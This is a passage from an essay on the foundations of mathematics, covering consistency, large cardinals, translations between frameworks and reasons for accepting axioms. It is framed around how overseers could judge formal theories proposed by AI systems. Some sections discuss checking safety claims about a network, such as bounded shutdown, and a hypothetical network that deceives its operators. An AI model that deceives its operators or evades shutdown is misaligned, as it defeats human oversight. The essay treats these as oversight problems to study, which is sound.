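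For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some n, a computer could confirm the failure by calculating the right side to enough decimal places. The 2026 proof needed no new axioms, but a proof that did would have convinced anyone who accepted that those axioms were consistent.

The guarantee can also settle some disputes between rival frameworks. If two consistent theories disagree about a statement of this form, with one proving that every number has P and the other proving that some number lacks it, the first theory is right.

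### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

The other theory in such a dispute proves something false while remaining consistent. Gödel's second theorem gives a way to build one.

Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a new theory. The axiom means that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms. If the new theory contained a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would prove that the added axiom is false and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is also consistent, but it proves the false statement that such a number exists.

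The theory never identifies which number is the code. For each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, it proves that this number is not the code. By the completeness theorem, the theory has a model, which contains all the ordinary numbers followed by extra ones larger than any of them. One of the extra numbers satisfies the formula that defines the code, but no one could write that number down.

A practical version of the example is a program that goes through every derivation in Peano arithmetic and stops when it finds a contradiction. The new theory proves that the program will stop. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program will run forever, so the theory is wrong about what a computer will do, and no search for a contradiction in the theory would reveal the error.

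Thus, if a consistent theory proves that something never happens, the claim is true as long as a computer could detect it happening. But the theory can still prove a false claim that something eventually happens. Ruling this out requires a stronger property called 1-consistency, which means that the theory proves no false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. An overseer can often avoid the problem by asking for the number itself, since a computer can check it. This does not work for a claim such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", which asserts that for every number there is a larger pair. Neither a single example nor the consistency of the theory that proves it is enough to establish such a claim.

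### Two axioms that failed

In 1893 Frege published the first volume of his own system, in which he hoped to derive arithmetic from logic alone. The extension of a concept is roughly the collection of things that fall under it. According to Basic Law V, one of the system's axioms, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. In Frege's system, this seemingly harmless law meant that every concept has an extension that behaves like a set. In 1902, when the second volume was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction.

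Less than three years earlier, Frege had told Hilbert that true axioms need no consistency proof. He was right, but he had no reliable way to tell whether his own axioms were true, and a law he had thought belonged to logic led to a contradiction in a few lines.

The second axiom failed even though the specialists working with it knew about Russell's paradox. Many large cardinal axioms assert that one can map the universe of sets into a universe inside it, moving some sets but preserving everything that is true of them. The axioms are stronger when the inner universe contains more of the whole. In his 1967 thesis, William Reinhardt proposed letting the inner universe be the whole universe, which the online article *Kunen inconsistency* calls the "natural limit of this trend". Kenneth Kunen soon proved that this contradicts ZFC, in a paper published in 1971. According to *On a cofinal Reinhardt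 embedding without Powerset* (2024), nobody has derived a contradiction from any of four standard axioms that are only slightly weaker than Reinhardt's.

Kunen's proof used the axiom of choice, and Mohammd (2025) writes in *Reinhardt Cardinals and Eventually Dominating Functions* that it is still unknown whether Reinhardt's axiom leads to a contradiction without choice. McCallum (2026) offers a proof that it does in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*, but specialists do not seem to consider the question settled. In November 2026, Duncan, Goldberg and Karagila wrote in *Large cardinals, small violations of choice* that two of Hugh Woodin's conjectures, both still unproved, would be enough to rule out Reinhardt's axiom.

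Kunen's argument also rules out a weaker axiom, which says that a map of this kind exists from a certain initial part of the universe to itself. Schlutzenberg (2024), in *On the consistency of ZF with an elementary embedding from Vλ+2*, showed that this weaker axiom is consistent with the other axioms once choice is dropped, provided that a large cardinal axiom called I0 is consistent with ZFC. Because an axiom can contradict one set of axioms and be apparently consistent with another, an overseer must judge it together with the axioms it will be combined with.

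### Years without a contradiction

No theory of interest can prove its own consistency, so people's confidence in ZFC rests partly on having used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. Basic Law V lasted nine years and Reinhardt's axiom only a few. These examples don show that contradictions usually come to light quickly, because they include only contradictions that people have found, and any that take two centuries to find would still be unknown.

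There is also no general rule for how long to search for a contradiction before concluding that there is none. A computer can list the derivations from a set of axioms one by one, so it will eventually find any contradiction, but it will run forever if there is none. No general formula can calculate from the axioms a maximum length for the shortest contradiction. With such a limit, a computer could decide whether any finite list of axioms was consistent by checking every derivation up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every finite list. Dean argues that Frege was right, in a precise sense, to think that proving consistency is in general as hard as it can be.

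A failed search for a contradiction is still evidence of consistency, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a contradiction if there were one. Suppose an overseer thinks an axiom has a 50% chance of being inconsistent, and that a search would have an 80% chance of finding a contradiction if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance of inconsistency falls to about 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, it falls only to about 47%. Years of ordinary use may be closer to the weaker search, because most mathematicians are trying to prove theorems and stay away from the places where a contradiction is likely.

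Results from 2026 suggest that human failure to refute a claim is weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Xena (2026), in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, recounts that on 20 May ChatGPT disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomials can undo a transformation made with other polynomials. The conjecture dated from 1939, yet the counterexample was easy to check. minimaxir (2026), in *jacobian conjecture*, quotes a user who watched Claude Code verify it in seven ways.

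A contradiction in a set of axioms is also a finite object that is easy to check once found, so AI systems could search for contradictions in the same way. This idea predates current models. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues describe a tool that picks out groups of related axioms from a large collection and passes each group to an automatic prover. In a 2014 talk, Friedman proposed a computer investigation that would either find an inconsistency in certain large cardinal axioms or "arguably" confirm that they are consistent.

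If an AI searches for a contradiction and finds one, the overseer can check the derivation with a proof assistant without having to trust the AI. If it finds none, the overseer has to know how good the AI is at searching, and fluent answers about set theory are a poor guide to that. The set theorist Karagila asked ChatGPT to explain one of his own consistency proofs, and its explanation included a step in which one cardinal was both the least measurable and the least inaccessible in a model of ZFC. This is impossible because, in ZFC, every measurable cardinal has inaccessible cardinals below it.

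A better guide would be how often the searcher finds known contradictions. The overseer could measure this by planting contradictions in theories that resemble the proposal and counting how many the searcher finds. Frege's and Reinhardt's axioms would be poor tests because any current model was trained on text about them, so experts would have to construct new examples. Even a good score would be little evidence that the searcher can find contradictions much deeper than the planted ones. As with the tests of a definition, someone other than the proposer should run the search.

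### Proposals A and C

The system behind Proposal A should first supply a relative consistency proof. ZFC cannot prove that ZFC plus the new axiom is consistent, because that would also prove ZFC consistent. But the system might show that the combination is consistent if ZFC is, or if ZFC plus some familiar large cardinal axiom is. The overseer would then take no greater risk of contradiction than set theorists already take when they use ZFC or that large cardinal axiom.

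Such a proof would not confirm the axiom's answer to the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, and no computer can check these one by one for a counterexample. If the rival axiom is also consistent, consistency does not favor either one.

The overseer should therefore ask whether any of the dozen other questions that A settles are about whole numbers. If ZFC plus A is consistent and proves that some equation has no whole-number solutions, the equation has none. Mathematicians could rely on that result without deciding whether A is true. They could also test it by trying numbers, since a single solution would show that ZFC plus A is inconsistent. Some axioms, including the continuum hypothesis, are conservative over ZFC for statements about whole numbers, which means that any such statement they can be used to prove already follows from ZFC. An axiom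 of this kind would add no risk of error about whole numbers, but it would also give mathematicians no new results about them to test.

Proposal C might benefit more. Suppose its theory includes a computable model of a network and its surroundings, and proves that the modelled network takes only actions on a permitted list at every step. A computer can check any given step, so the guarantee applies. If the theory is consistent, the modelled network never takes an action outside the list, even if the overseer cannot understand the theory's concepts or doubts that they refer to anything.

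The overseer of C should insist on safety claims with explicit limits, such as "The network shuts down within a thousand steps of every request." A consistent theory cannot prove this claim if it is false, because a computer could detect any failure. Without the limit, the claim would be only that the network eventually shuts down after every request, and a consistent theory can be wrong about what eventually happens.

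Frege's objection applies to C as well. The theory might classify a network as safe and also allow that it deceives its operators, with no axiom connecting the two terms. A search for contradictions would find none, just as it finds none in the sentences about Jones. Somebody who knows what the words mean has to notice the conflict and add the missing axiom.

A consistent theory can also misdescribe the actual network. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, complained in 1925 that Hilbert was securing the consistency of analysis and not its truth. He suggested treating mathematics like theoretical physics, where people compare a whole system with experience because they cannot test each statement separately. The overseer of C would likewise have to check whether real networks behave as the model predicts in circumstances that experimenters can stage.

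## Translating a new framework into an old one

Hilbert defended his axioms for geometry by translating them into statements about numbers, so that "point" meant a pair of numbers. Mathematicians have rescued several suspect frameworks this way, restating them in a language they already trusted. A translation is unusually good evidence for an overseer because accepting it requires no new assumptions. In the best-known cases, though, the translation came decades or centuries after people started using the framework.

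### Interpretations and models

An interpretation is a translation that turns every theorem of the new theory into a theorem of the old one. It replaces each basic term of the new theory with an expression from the old one and leaves "not", "and" and "if" unchanged. If the new theory proved both P and not-P, the old theory would prove the translation of P and its negation, so it would be inconsistent too. Anyone who already relies on the old theory can therefore adopt the new one without any added risk of contradiction, and can use the translation to understand each new claim in familiar terms. An interpretation also shows how to construct a model of the new theory, meaning objects that satisfy its axioms, from any model of the old one.

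Even if a new framework can be translated into an old one, its axioms may be false in the sense their proposer intended. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves a falsehood if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, a theory extended in this way can always be interpreted in the original theory. The translation works by changing what counts as a number. An overseer therefore has to read the translation as well as confirm that it works.

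### The square root of −121

In 1545 Girolamo Cardano published a method for solving cubic equations. To solve x³ = 15x + 4 by this method, write x as u + v. Multiplying out gives

(u + v)³ = 3uv(u + v) + u³ + v³,

so u + v is a solution if 3uv = 15 and u³ + v³ = 4. Since uv = 5, the product of u³ and v³ is 125. By the ordinary formula for quadratic equations, two numbers with sum 4 and product 125 are 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. Hence

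x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Nobody knew of a number whose square was −121, and Cardano restricted his method to avoid such cases. Rafael Bombelli was puzzled, as Sherry and Katz (2013), in *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions*, recount, because he knew that this equation has three ordinary solutions: 4, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3. In his *Algebra* of 1572 he gave rules for calculating with √−1. *The restoration of Book X of the Elements* (2025) traces his approach to Euclid's theory of expressions such as a + √b, which he imitated closely. With these rules he could find the cube roots:

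(2 + √−1)² = 4 + 4√−1 − 1 = 3 + 4√−1

(2 + √−1)³ = (3 + 4√−1)(2 + √−1) = 6 + 11√−1 − 4 = 2 + 11√−1

Since 11√−1 is √−121, one cube root is 2 + √−1. The other is 2 − √−1, and they add up to 4.

Someone who thinks √−1 is nonsense can still check the 4 by substituting it into the equation. Cardano had earlier tried to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40, and got 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. Multiplying them gives 25 + 15 = 40, but only by the disputed rules, so the check would not convince a sceptic. The sceptic could also point out that no two ordinary numbers that add up to 10 have a product above 25.

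Bombelli could test each real solution separately. Leibniz later gave a general algebraic proof that Cardano's formula satisfies the equation, even when the calculation involves roots of negative numbers. For some cubics, these roots are unavoidable. In 1843 Pierre Wantzel proved that if a cubic with rational coefficients has three real solutions, all irrational, none of them can be written using only rational numbers, arithmetic and real roots. One such equation is x³ = 3x + 1.

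The translation came in the nineteenth century. Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand drew the new quantities as points in a plane, and Gauss's discussion of 1831 gave this picture wide authority, according to Krasnok (2026), in *From False Roots to Phasors*. In 1837 William Rowan Hamilton published a version that needed no picture. A complex number is a pair of real numbers, with two rules:

(a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d)

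(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The pair (a, 0) represents the real number a, and (0, 1) represents √−1 because its square is (−1, 0). Bombelli's calculation becomes (2, 1)³ = (2, 11), which is ordinary arithmetic. The pairs also show which old rules fail. The rule √a × √b = √(ab) holds for positive numbers but not when a and b are both −1, because √−1 × √−1 is −1 and the square root of (−1)(−1) is 1. Mathlib also defines complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, so its statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about such pairs.

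### Infinitesimals

Leibniz published his calculus in 1684. To find the slope of the curve y = x², he let x grow by an infinitely small amount dx. The height of the curve then grows by 2x·dx + dx², and dividing by dx gives 2x + dx. He discarded the dx, which left a slope of 2x. The method gave correct tangents and areas for many curves.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *The Analyst* (1734), objected that such arguments contradict themselves, because dividing by the increment requires it to be nonzero and discarding it requires it to be zero. He did not dispute the results: "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic".

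Berkeley thought calculus worked because two errors in it cancelled, and he showed this for the tangent to a parabola. For example, over a step of 0.21 to the right from the point (1, 1), the curve y² = x rises by 0.1, because 1.1² = 1.21, while its tangent rises by 0.105. Using the curve's rise in place of the tangent's therefore gives a result 0.005 too low. But the calculus rule for the curve's rise ignores the square of that rise and gives 0.105, which is 0.005 too high. The two errors cancel exactly, whatever the size of the step. Mathematicians had arrived, Berkeley wrote, "though not at Science, yet at Truth". His explanation fits the examples he worked through but gives no general reason to expect errors to cancel.

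In the nineteenth century Bolzano, Cauchy and Weierstrass developed a way of stating the results without infinitesimals. In their terms, "the slope of x² is 2x" means that for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that, whenever h is not zero and lies between −δ and δ,

((x + h)² − x²)/h is within ε of 2x.

The fraction equals 2x + h, so δ = ε works. Berkeley's objection does not arise because h is always an ordinary nonzero number. Leibniz himself had suggested similar paraphrases, but Sherry and Katz explain that he could not carry them out in general. Doing so became possible only with the work of Weierstrass, Dedekind and Cantor.

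Reformulating calculus with limits preserved its theorems but removed infinitesimals. Bertrand Russell called infinitesimals "unnecessary, erroneous, and self-contradictory", which *A Philosophical History of Infinitesimals* (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026) quotes as part of a long campaign against them. Felix Klein was more careful, saying that nobody had yet achieved a rigorous theory of infinitesimals but not ruling one out. He said such a theory would first have to prove the mean value theorem.

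Abraham Robinson produced such a theory in 1961. His construction starts with all true first-order statements about the real numbers and adds a new name, d, with the axioms d > 0, d < 1, d < 1/2, d < 1/3 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and every finite set of them holds for some small enough ordinary number. The whole list is therefore consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, d is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

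The enlarged system obeys the same first-order laws as the real numbers, which is how it passes Klein's test. Every finite number in it is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. The slope of x² is the standard part of 2x + dx, which is 2x. Robinson replaces 2x + dx with the nearest real number rather than setting dx to zero. Kanovei and colleagues argue that Leibniz meant much the same when he treated quantities as equal up to negligible terms. Other historians dispute how much of Robinson's theory was already in Leibniz.

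Russell was wrong, however, to call infinitesimals self-contradictory. In the 1970s Edward Nelson and Karel Hrbacek each gave axioms for infinitesimals that are a conservative extension of ZFC, so these axioms are consistent if ZFC is.

### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive this from his other axioms. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published a geometry with many such lines. Neither found a contradiction in it, but *Hyperbolic Geometry and Distance Functions on Discrete Groups* (2007) points out that mathematicians of the time had sound mathematical reasons to be cautious about it.

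Eugenio Beltrami supplied a translation in 1868. Take an ordinary circle of radius 1. Let "point" mean a point inside the circle and "line" mean a chord without its ends. Through a point not on a given chord, one can draw any number of chords that miss it, so the parallel postulate fails. Distance has to change too, or lines would have a finite length. A point that an ordinary ruler puts at r from the centre counts as being at a distance of

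½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, this distance is about 1.5, 2.6 and 3.8. It grows without limit as r approaches 1, so the edge of the circle is infinitely far away. With angles redefined to match, all of Euclid's axioms except the parallel postulate hold. A contradiction in the new geometry would therefore be a contradiction in Euclid's, so if Euclid's geometry is consistent, nobody can derive the parallel postulate from the other axioms.

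Beltrami's own aim, according to MacTutor's *Eugenio Beltrami*, was to give the new geometry "a real foundation" that would spare mathematicians a new kind of entity. Jules Hoüel noted in 1870 what the model implied about the postulate. Luigi Cremona had worried that describing non-Euclidean geometry in Euclidean terms was circular, and Beltrami held the paper back for a time. The argument is not circular, because it concludes only that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is.

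### The years before a translation

The delays depend on what one counts as the start, but they were long on any reckoning.

| Framework | In use from | Translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers | Bombelli's rules, 1572 | Hamilton's pairs, 1837 | 265 years |
| Calculus, without infinitesimals | Leibniz, 1684 | Limits and constructed real numbers, about 1872 | about 190 years |
| Calculus, with infinitesimals | Leibniz, 1684 | Robinson, 1961 | 277 years |
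| Non-Euclidean geometry | Lobachevsky, 1829 | Beltrami, 1868 | 39 years |

Bombelli could have written down the rule for multiplying pairs, which uses only arithmetic he knew. Robinson needed twentieth-century logic, though perhaps not much of it. Kanovei and colleagues describe a recent theory of infinitesimals that adds just three axioms to set theory, and they suggest that logicians could have found something similar a century ago, though this is easier to believe now that the axioms exist. Still, few people look for a translation they have been taught is impossible. An overseer should ask an AI system to supply a translation along with its framework, since a proof assistant can check that the translation turns theorems of the new framework into theorems of the old one. Failure to supply a translation would not prove that the framework is unsound.

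An overseer in 1600 could have used Cardano's formula to look for solutions and accepted every real one that satisfied the original equation when substituted into it. It would have been sensible to set aside 5 + √−15, because only the disputed rules for square roots of negative numbers could confirm it.

Calculus was harder to handle this way because its users wanted general rules. They could check many areas against Archimedes' methods, and slopes by calculating with small finite steps. Berkeley replied that anyone who defends principles by their conclusions must "take up with Induction, and bid adieu to Demonstration." He was right about that, but induction from many successes is a good enough reason to use a rule on similar problems. It is a weaker reason when the problems change. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if continuous functions add up to a convergent series, the sum is continuous. Five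 years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …,

which equals x/2 until x reaches π and then jumps. Historians still argue over whether Cauchy's theorem was false or whether his infinitesimals gave it a different meaning. A sensible overseer would have kept a record of which results depended on the disputed rules, so that people could re-examine them if a rule failed.

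Nothing practical depended on non-Euclidean geometry in the 1830s, so mathematicians could explore it while everyone else waited. Rejecting the new framework outright would have been a mistake in all three cases, but those cases are famous partly because the frameworks turned out well.

The operator in Proposal C has less time. The theory's most important claim is about circumstances that nobody can stage, so, as with Cardano's 5 + √−15, people can confirm it only by using the theory's own rules. Until someone translates the theory, the overseer can use it to find weaknesses that engineers can confirm by other means, but should not treat a favourable result as proof of safety.

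### Keeping the theorems and losing the idea

A translation can preserve every theorem but lose what made the original framework worth having. Hamilton's rule for multiplying pairs looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen √−1 or the plane, where multiplying by √−1 is a quarter-turn. Archimedes' rigorous method could confirm an area only after someone had found the value another way, whereas infinitesimals helped people find it. Machover (1998), in *Analysis, nonstandard*, notes that proofs using Robinson's numbers are often easier and more intuitive than conventional ones, although both establish the same facts.

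This is a good argument against making people work in the translated language, but the translation can still justify work they do in the new one. Engineers and mathematicians calculate with complex numbers directly and almost never write them out as pairs of real numbers. ThatsMaths' *Infinitesimals* (2022) suggests that most mathematicians likewise rarely use Robinson's theory but are content to know that it could make their informal arguments rigorous.

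The loss is more serious when the overseer needs the original meaning. Suppose a translation of Proposal C turned "the network deceives its operators" into a statement about the sizes of certain numbers inside the network. Every theorem might remain provable, and the theory would be consistent if arithmetic is. But the overseer would still need evidence that those numbers have anything to do with deception. Frege raised the same objection to Hilbert's account of points.

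### When the new theory is stronger

Some theories cannot be translated into the accepted one because they prove new theorems of a certain kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the usual extensions of set theory has an interpretation in another exactly when the second proves every theorem of the first that has the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. So if the axiom in Proposal A let mathematicians prove that some equation has no whole-number solutions, and ZFC could not prove this, the overseer could not translate the extended theory into ZFC.

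ZFC can interpret the theory formed by adding either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to it, so translation does not favour either. Another statement that can be added to ZFC is that every projective set is measurable. The projective sets are a large family of sets of real numbers that mathematicians can define from simple ones, and a set is measurable, roughly, if it has a well-defined total length. Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that ZFC with this statement added proves that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot interpret the larger theory.

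The overseer can then ask for a translation into something stronger than ZFC. The statement about projective sets can be translated into ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists, one of the weakest large cardinal axioms, and there is also a translation in the other direction. Set theorists have generally been able to match natural statements with large cardinal axioms in this way. This is enough for an overseer who already accepts the matching axiom, but one who doubts it needs some other reason to believe it, because translating it into ZFC cannot remove the doubt.

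## Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for an axiom

When set theorists defend an axiom they cannot translate into ZFC, they give two kinds of reason. An intrinsic reason comes from the concept the axiom describes, so anyone who understands what a set is should see, on reflection, that the axiom is true of sets. An extrinsic reason comes from the axiom's consequences and its success. Mathematicians gave both kinds of reason for the axiom of choice, which is now part of ZFC, and argued about it for decades. If an AI system proposed an axiom about a concept no human had, nobody could assess the intrinsic reasons for it, and it would seem that overseers could judge it only by the extrinsic ones.

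### The dispute over the axiom of choice

According to the axiom of choice, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can describe that function. The axiom isn't needed for finitely many sets, or when a rule can do the picking. From infinitely many pairs of shoes, for instance, one can take every left shoe. But no such rule works for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, because nothing distinguishes one sock in a pair from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* contrasts pairs of real numbers, from which one can take the smaller, with pairs of arbitrary sets of real numbers, for which there is no obvious rule.

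Ernst Zermelo introduced the axiom in September 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, which Cantor had believed since 1883. A well-ordering is an arrangement in which every non-empty part of the set has a first member. Order by size is a well-ordering of the whole numbers from 1 upwards, but not of the real numbers, because there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Zermelo started with a function that picks a member from every non-empty part of a set M. He put the member picked from the whole of M first and the member picked from what remained second, and continued, through infinitely many steps if necessary, until nothing was left. The real numbers therefore have a well-ordering, but the proof gives no way of finding one.

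Émile Borel objected to Zermelo's proof in print, and Hadamard (1905) published the correspondence that followed as *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles*. René Baire denied that being given a set means being given all its subsets, so he saw no meaning in picking a member from each subset. Henri Lebesgue asked whether anyone can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He thought this was a matter of convention, but that mathematicians could build solidly only if they insisted on a definition. He also wondered how Zermelo could be sure of referring to the same selection throughout the proof when he had done nothing to identify it.

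Jacques Hadamard replied that an object can exist even if no one can describe it, because what people can describe is a fact about their minds. He argued that since the invention of calculus, mathematics had advanced by accepting notions that earlier mathematicians had rejected because they could not describe them. In the last letter, Borel offered a compromise. He was willing to use arguments like Zermelo's the way physicists use some of their theories, as guides to results that one must then verify by other means. Hadamard expected that neither side would ever change its position.

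Zermelo answered critics of the axiom of choice in 1908 with both intrinsic and extrinsic reasons. *Believing the Axioms. I* (Maddy, 1988) quotes them at length. Cantor, Dedekind and others had used the axiom for years without stating it, and Zermelo thought only its self-evidence could explain this. Maddy adds that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue had also used it without noticing. But Zermelo conceded that self-evidence is partly subjective, whereas people could decide objectively whether science needed the axiom. "Principles must be judged from the point of view of science", he wrote, and not the other way round. He listed seven theorems and problems that he believed nobody could deal with without the axiom. One of the theorems is that if the elements of each set in an infinite sequence can be listed, then the elements of all the sets together can be put in a single list. The proof needs the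 axiom because a mathematician must first choose a listing for every set.

The critics' unwitting use of the axiom is better evidence for it than Zermelo's own intuition, since they had no wish to support it. But this evidence is not conclusive, because before Russell's paradox many mathematicians also assumed that every property determines a set, which is false.

The argument from need grew stronger with time. B. L. van der Waerden's influential 1930 textbook, *Modern Algebra*, relied on the axiom. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove it from the second edition of 1937, but other algebraists protested so strongly at the loss of theorems that he restored it in the third. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski had used the axiom to prove that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The pieces are so irregular that they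 have no volume, so the result violates no theorem about volume, but it made people more suspicious of the axiom. In the 1930s Gödel removed the fear that the axiom of choice would introduce a new contradiction by proving that it is consistent with the other axioms, if they are themselves consistent.

It could not make the axiom obvious to people who found it false. Schechter retells Tarski's story about a paper proving the axiom equivalent to another statement about infinite sets. Maurice Fréchet turned the paper down because an implication between two well-known truths was nothing new, and Lebesgue did so because an implication between two false statements was of no interest.

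### Russell's regressive method

Bertrand Russell gave the argument from need a general form in 1907. Mathematicians present axioms before theorems, but Russell thought they usually come to know them in the opposite order. People are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any axiom from which a logician might derive it. They believe the axioms because the right theorems follow from them, much as physicists believe a law because it accounts for what they observe. Russell called this the regressive method.

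Russell also thought that theorems become more certain when they are derived from axioms. According to Mayo-Wilson's *Russell on Logicism and Coherence* (2011), he held that if one obvious statement follows from another, both become more certain than either would be alone. In a large system with many such connections, he thought the certainty could become almost complete.

The difficulty, Mayo-Wilson points out, is that mathematics has many consistent axiomatisations. Russell used his method to defend the axiom of reducibility, a technical assumption he needed to recover ordinary mathematics in his own system. In 1925 Frank Ramsey showed how to recover the same mathematics from a simpler system without that axiom, and arithmetic revealed no error in either system.

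Suppose, for example, that an overseer gives one axiom a 20% chance of being true and a rival 10%, and that both imply a theorem with a 50% chance. If someone then confirms the theorem, the axioms' chances double to 40% and 20%, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. Only a consequence that the rivals do not share can change that ratio.

Proposal A adds an axiom to ZFC, which already proves the theorems of familiar mathematics. Recovering those theorems therefore gives the proposal no support, and it needs new consequences instead.

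### Gödel's two kinds of reason

Gödel discussed such consequences in a 1947 essay on the continuum hypothesis, which he revised in 1964. He thought some new axioms would spell out what the concept of set already contains, and that a deeper understanding of the concept would let people recognise others. He also held that mathematicians could judge an axiom by its success, even if it had no intrinsic necessity. He mentioned several marks of success, which are evidence of different things.

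He valued consequences that mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom. These are checkable consequences, meaning people can test them without relying on the framework under test. His example was the use of analysis in number theory. In 1896 Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used complex numbers to prove that the number of primes up to n is approximately n/ln n for large n. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs that avoided complex analysis. Someone who distrusted the theory of real and complex numbers could then see that it had given the right answer.

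Every axiom that is consistent with ZFC passes this test, whether it is true or false. Suppose that ZFC plus such an axiom proves a theorem E, and that ZFC alone can either prove or refute E. ZFC cannot refute E, because the larger theory would then prove both E and not-E, which would make it inconsistent. So ZFC proves E. The continuum hypothesis and its negation are each consistent with ZFC, so both pass. Gödel's comparison of axioms with physical theories fails here, because an experiment can refute a physical theory even when the theory is consistent.

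A long run of successes is still good evidence that an axiom is consistent, especially if someone was trying to refute it. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, describe how the set theorist Donald Martin felt certain that he was about to refute a new axiom by finding a false consequence. Instead, he found a proof from the standard axioms for each consequence he checked. They regard this as prediction and confirmation, as in the sciences. The axiom could certainly have failed this test. An overseer convinced in this way that an axiom is consistent can also trust it when it implies that every number has some checkable property.

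Gödel also wanted axioms to make proofs simpler and easier to find, and to let one proof replace many. That is useful even to a sceptic, who can use the axiom to save work. But shorter proofs alone are little evidence for an axiom. A theorem that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published in 1971 implies that adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC shortens some proofs by any factor one likes, and that adding its negation does the same for others. An overseer therefore has to ask which theorems get shorter proofs and whether anyone cares about those theorems.

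The last mark is the power to solve open problems. Gödel thought an axiom might be so rich in consequences and methods that mathematicians would have to accept it at least in the sense that they accept an established physical theory. Rival axioms can differ on this mark, since one may provide a method with many uses while the other gives only isolated answers. But if a rival to the axiom in Proposal A settles all the same questions the opposite way, counting solved problems does not favor either axiom.

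### Maddy's defence of extrinsic reasons

If overseers consistently rejected extrinsic reasons as too weak to justify an axiom, they would put ZFC in doubt too. Maddy went through its axioms and found that their supporters had relied on extrinsic reasons from the start. Supporters of the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists, argue that nobody can construct the real numbers from finite sets alone. The axiom of replacement lets mathematicians form a new set by replacing each member of an old one with something else. George Boolos's reason for adopting it was that it had many desirable consequences and, apparently, no undesirable ones. Some supporters defend even the principle that sets with the same members are identical as simpler and more convenient than the alternatives. Maddy concluded that the standard axioms come first in textbooks because of historical accident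 and have no special claim to be known.

Some philosophers reject extrinsic reasons altogether. Mary Tiles objects that set theory is supposed to provide the foundations of mathematics, so it is circular to justify its axioms by the theorems that rest on them. Russell's view that the theorems are better known than the axioms offers an answer. William Tait's objection is harder to answer. He argues that accepting an axiom about sets because it is successful is like adding points at infinity to Euclidean space because they are useful. Projective geometry has such points and is excellent mathematics, but its success does not show that Euclidean space contains them.

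In *Defending the Axioms* (2011), Maddy went further and argued that intrinsic reasons matter only because they tend to lead to extrinsic benefits. On her view, good axioms track what she calls mathematical depth, which includes fruitfulness and effectiveness. She holds that depth is objective, so a whole community of mathematicians could overlook it or follow a fashion away from it. Depth could even determine whether the continuum hypothesis is true without anyone ever finding out.

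Heron, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, accepts only part of this. Whether an axiom has a particular virtue, such as connecting separate fields, may well be a mathematical fact. But which of two axioms is better overall also depends on how much each virtue counts. Suppose one axiom scores 8 for simplicity and 4 for the range of problems it solves, and another scores 4 and 7. If both virtues count equally, the first wins by 12 to 11. If range counts double, the second wins by 18 to 16. Nothing in set theory determines these weights, so Heron concludes that they come from people. Scientists can adjust their weights by seeing which theories predict well, but he thinks set theorists have no equivalent. His view is supported by the fact that every consistent axiom has a perfect record of verified consequences, so comparing those records cannot show which weights are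 better.

Maddy argues that depth is objective because facts about it explain why mathematicians cannot simply follow their whims. Heron replies that if she means objective facts constrain mathematicians, she assumes what she is trying to prove. If she means only that they feel constrained, objective depth is not obviously the best explanation. He concludes that two perfectly rational mathematicians who knew every logical fact could still disagree about which axioms to accept, and so about questions such as the continuum hypothesis.

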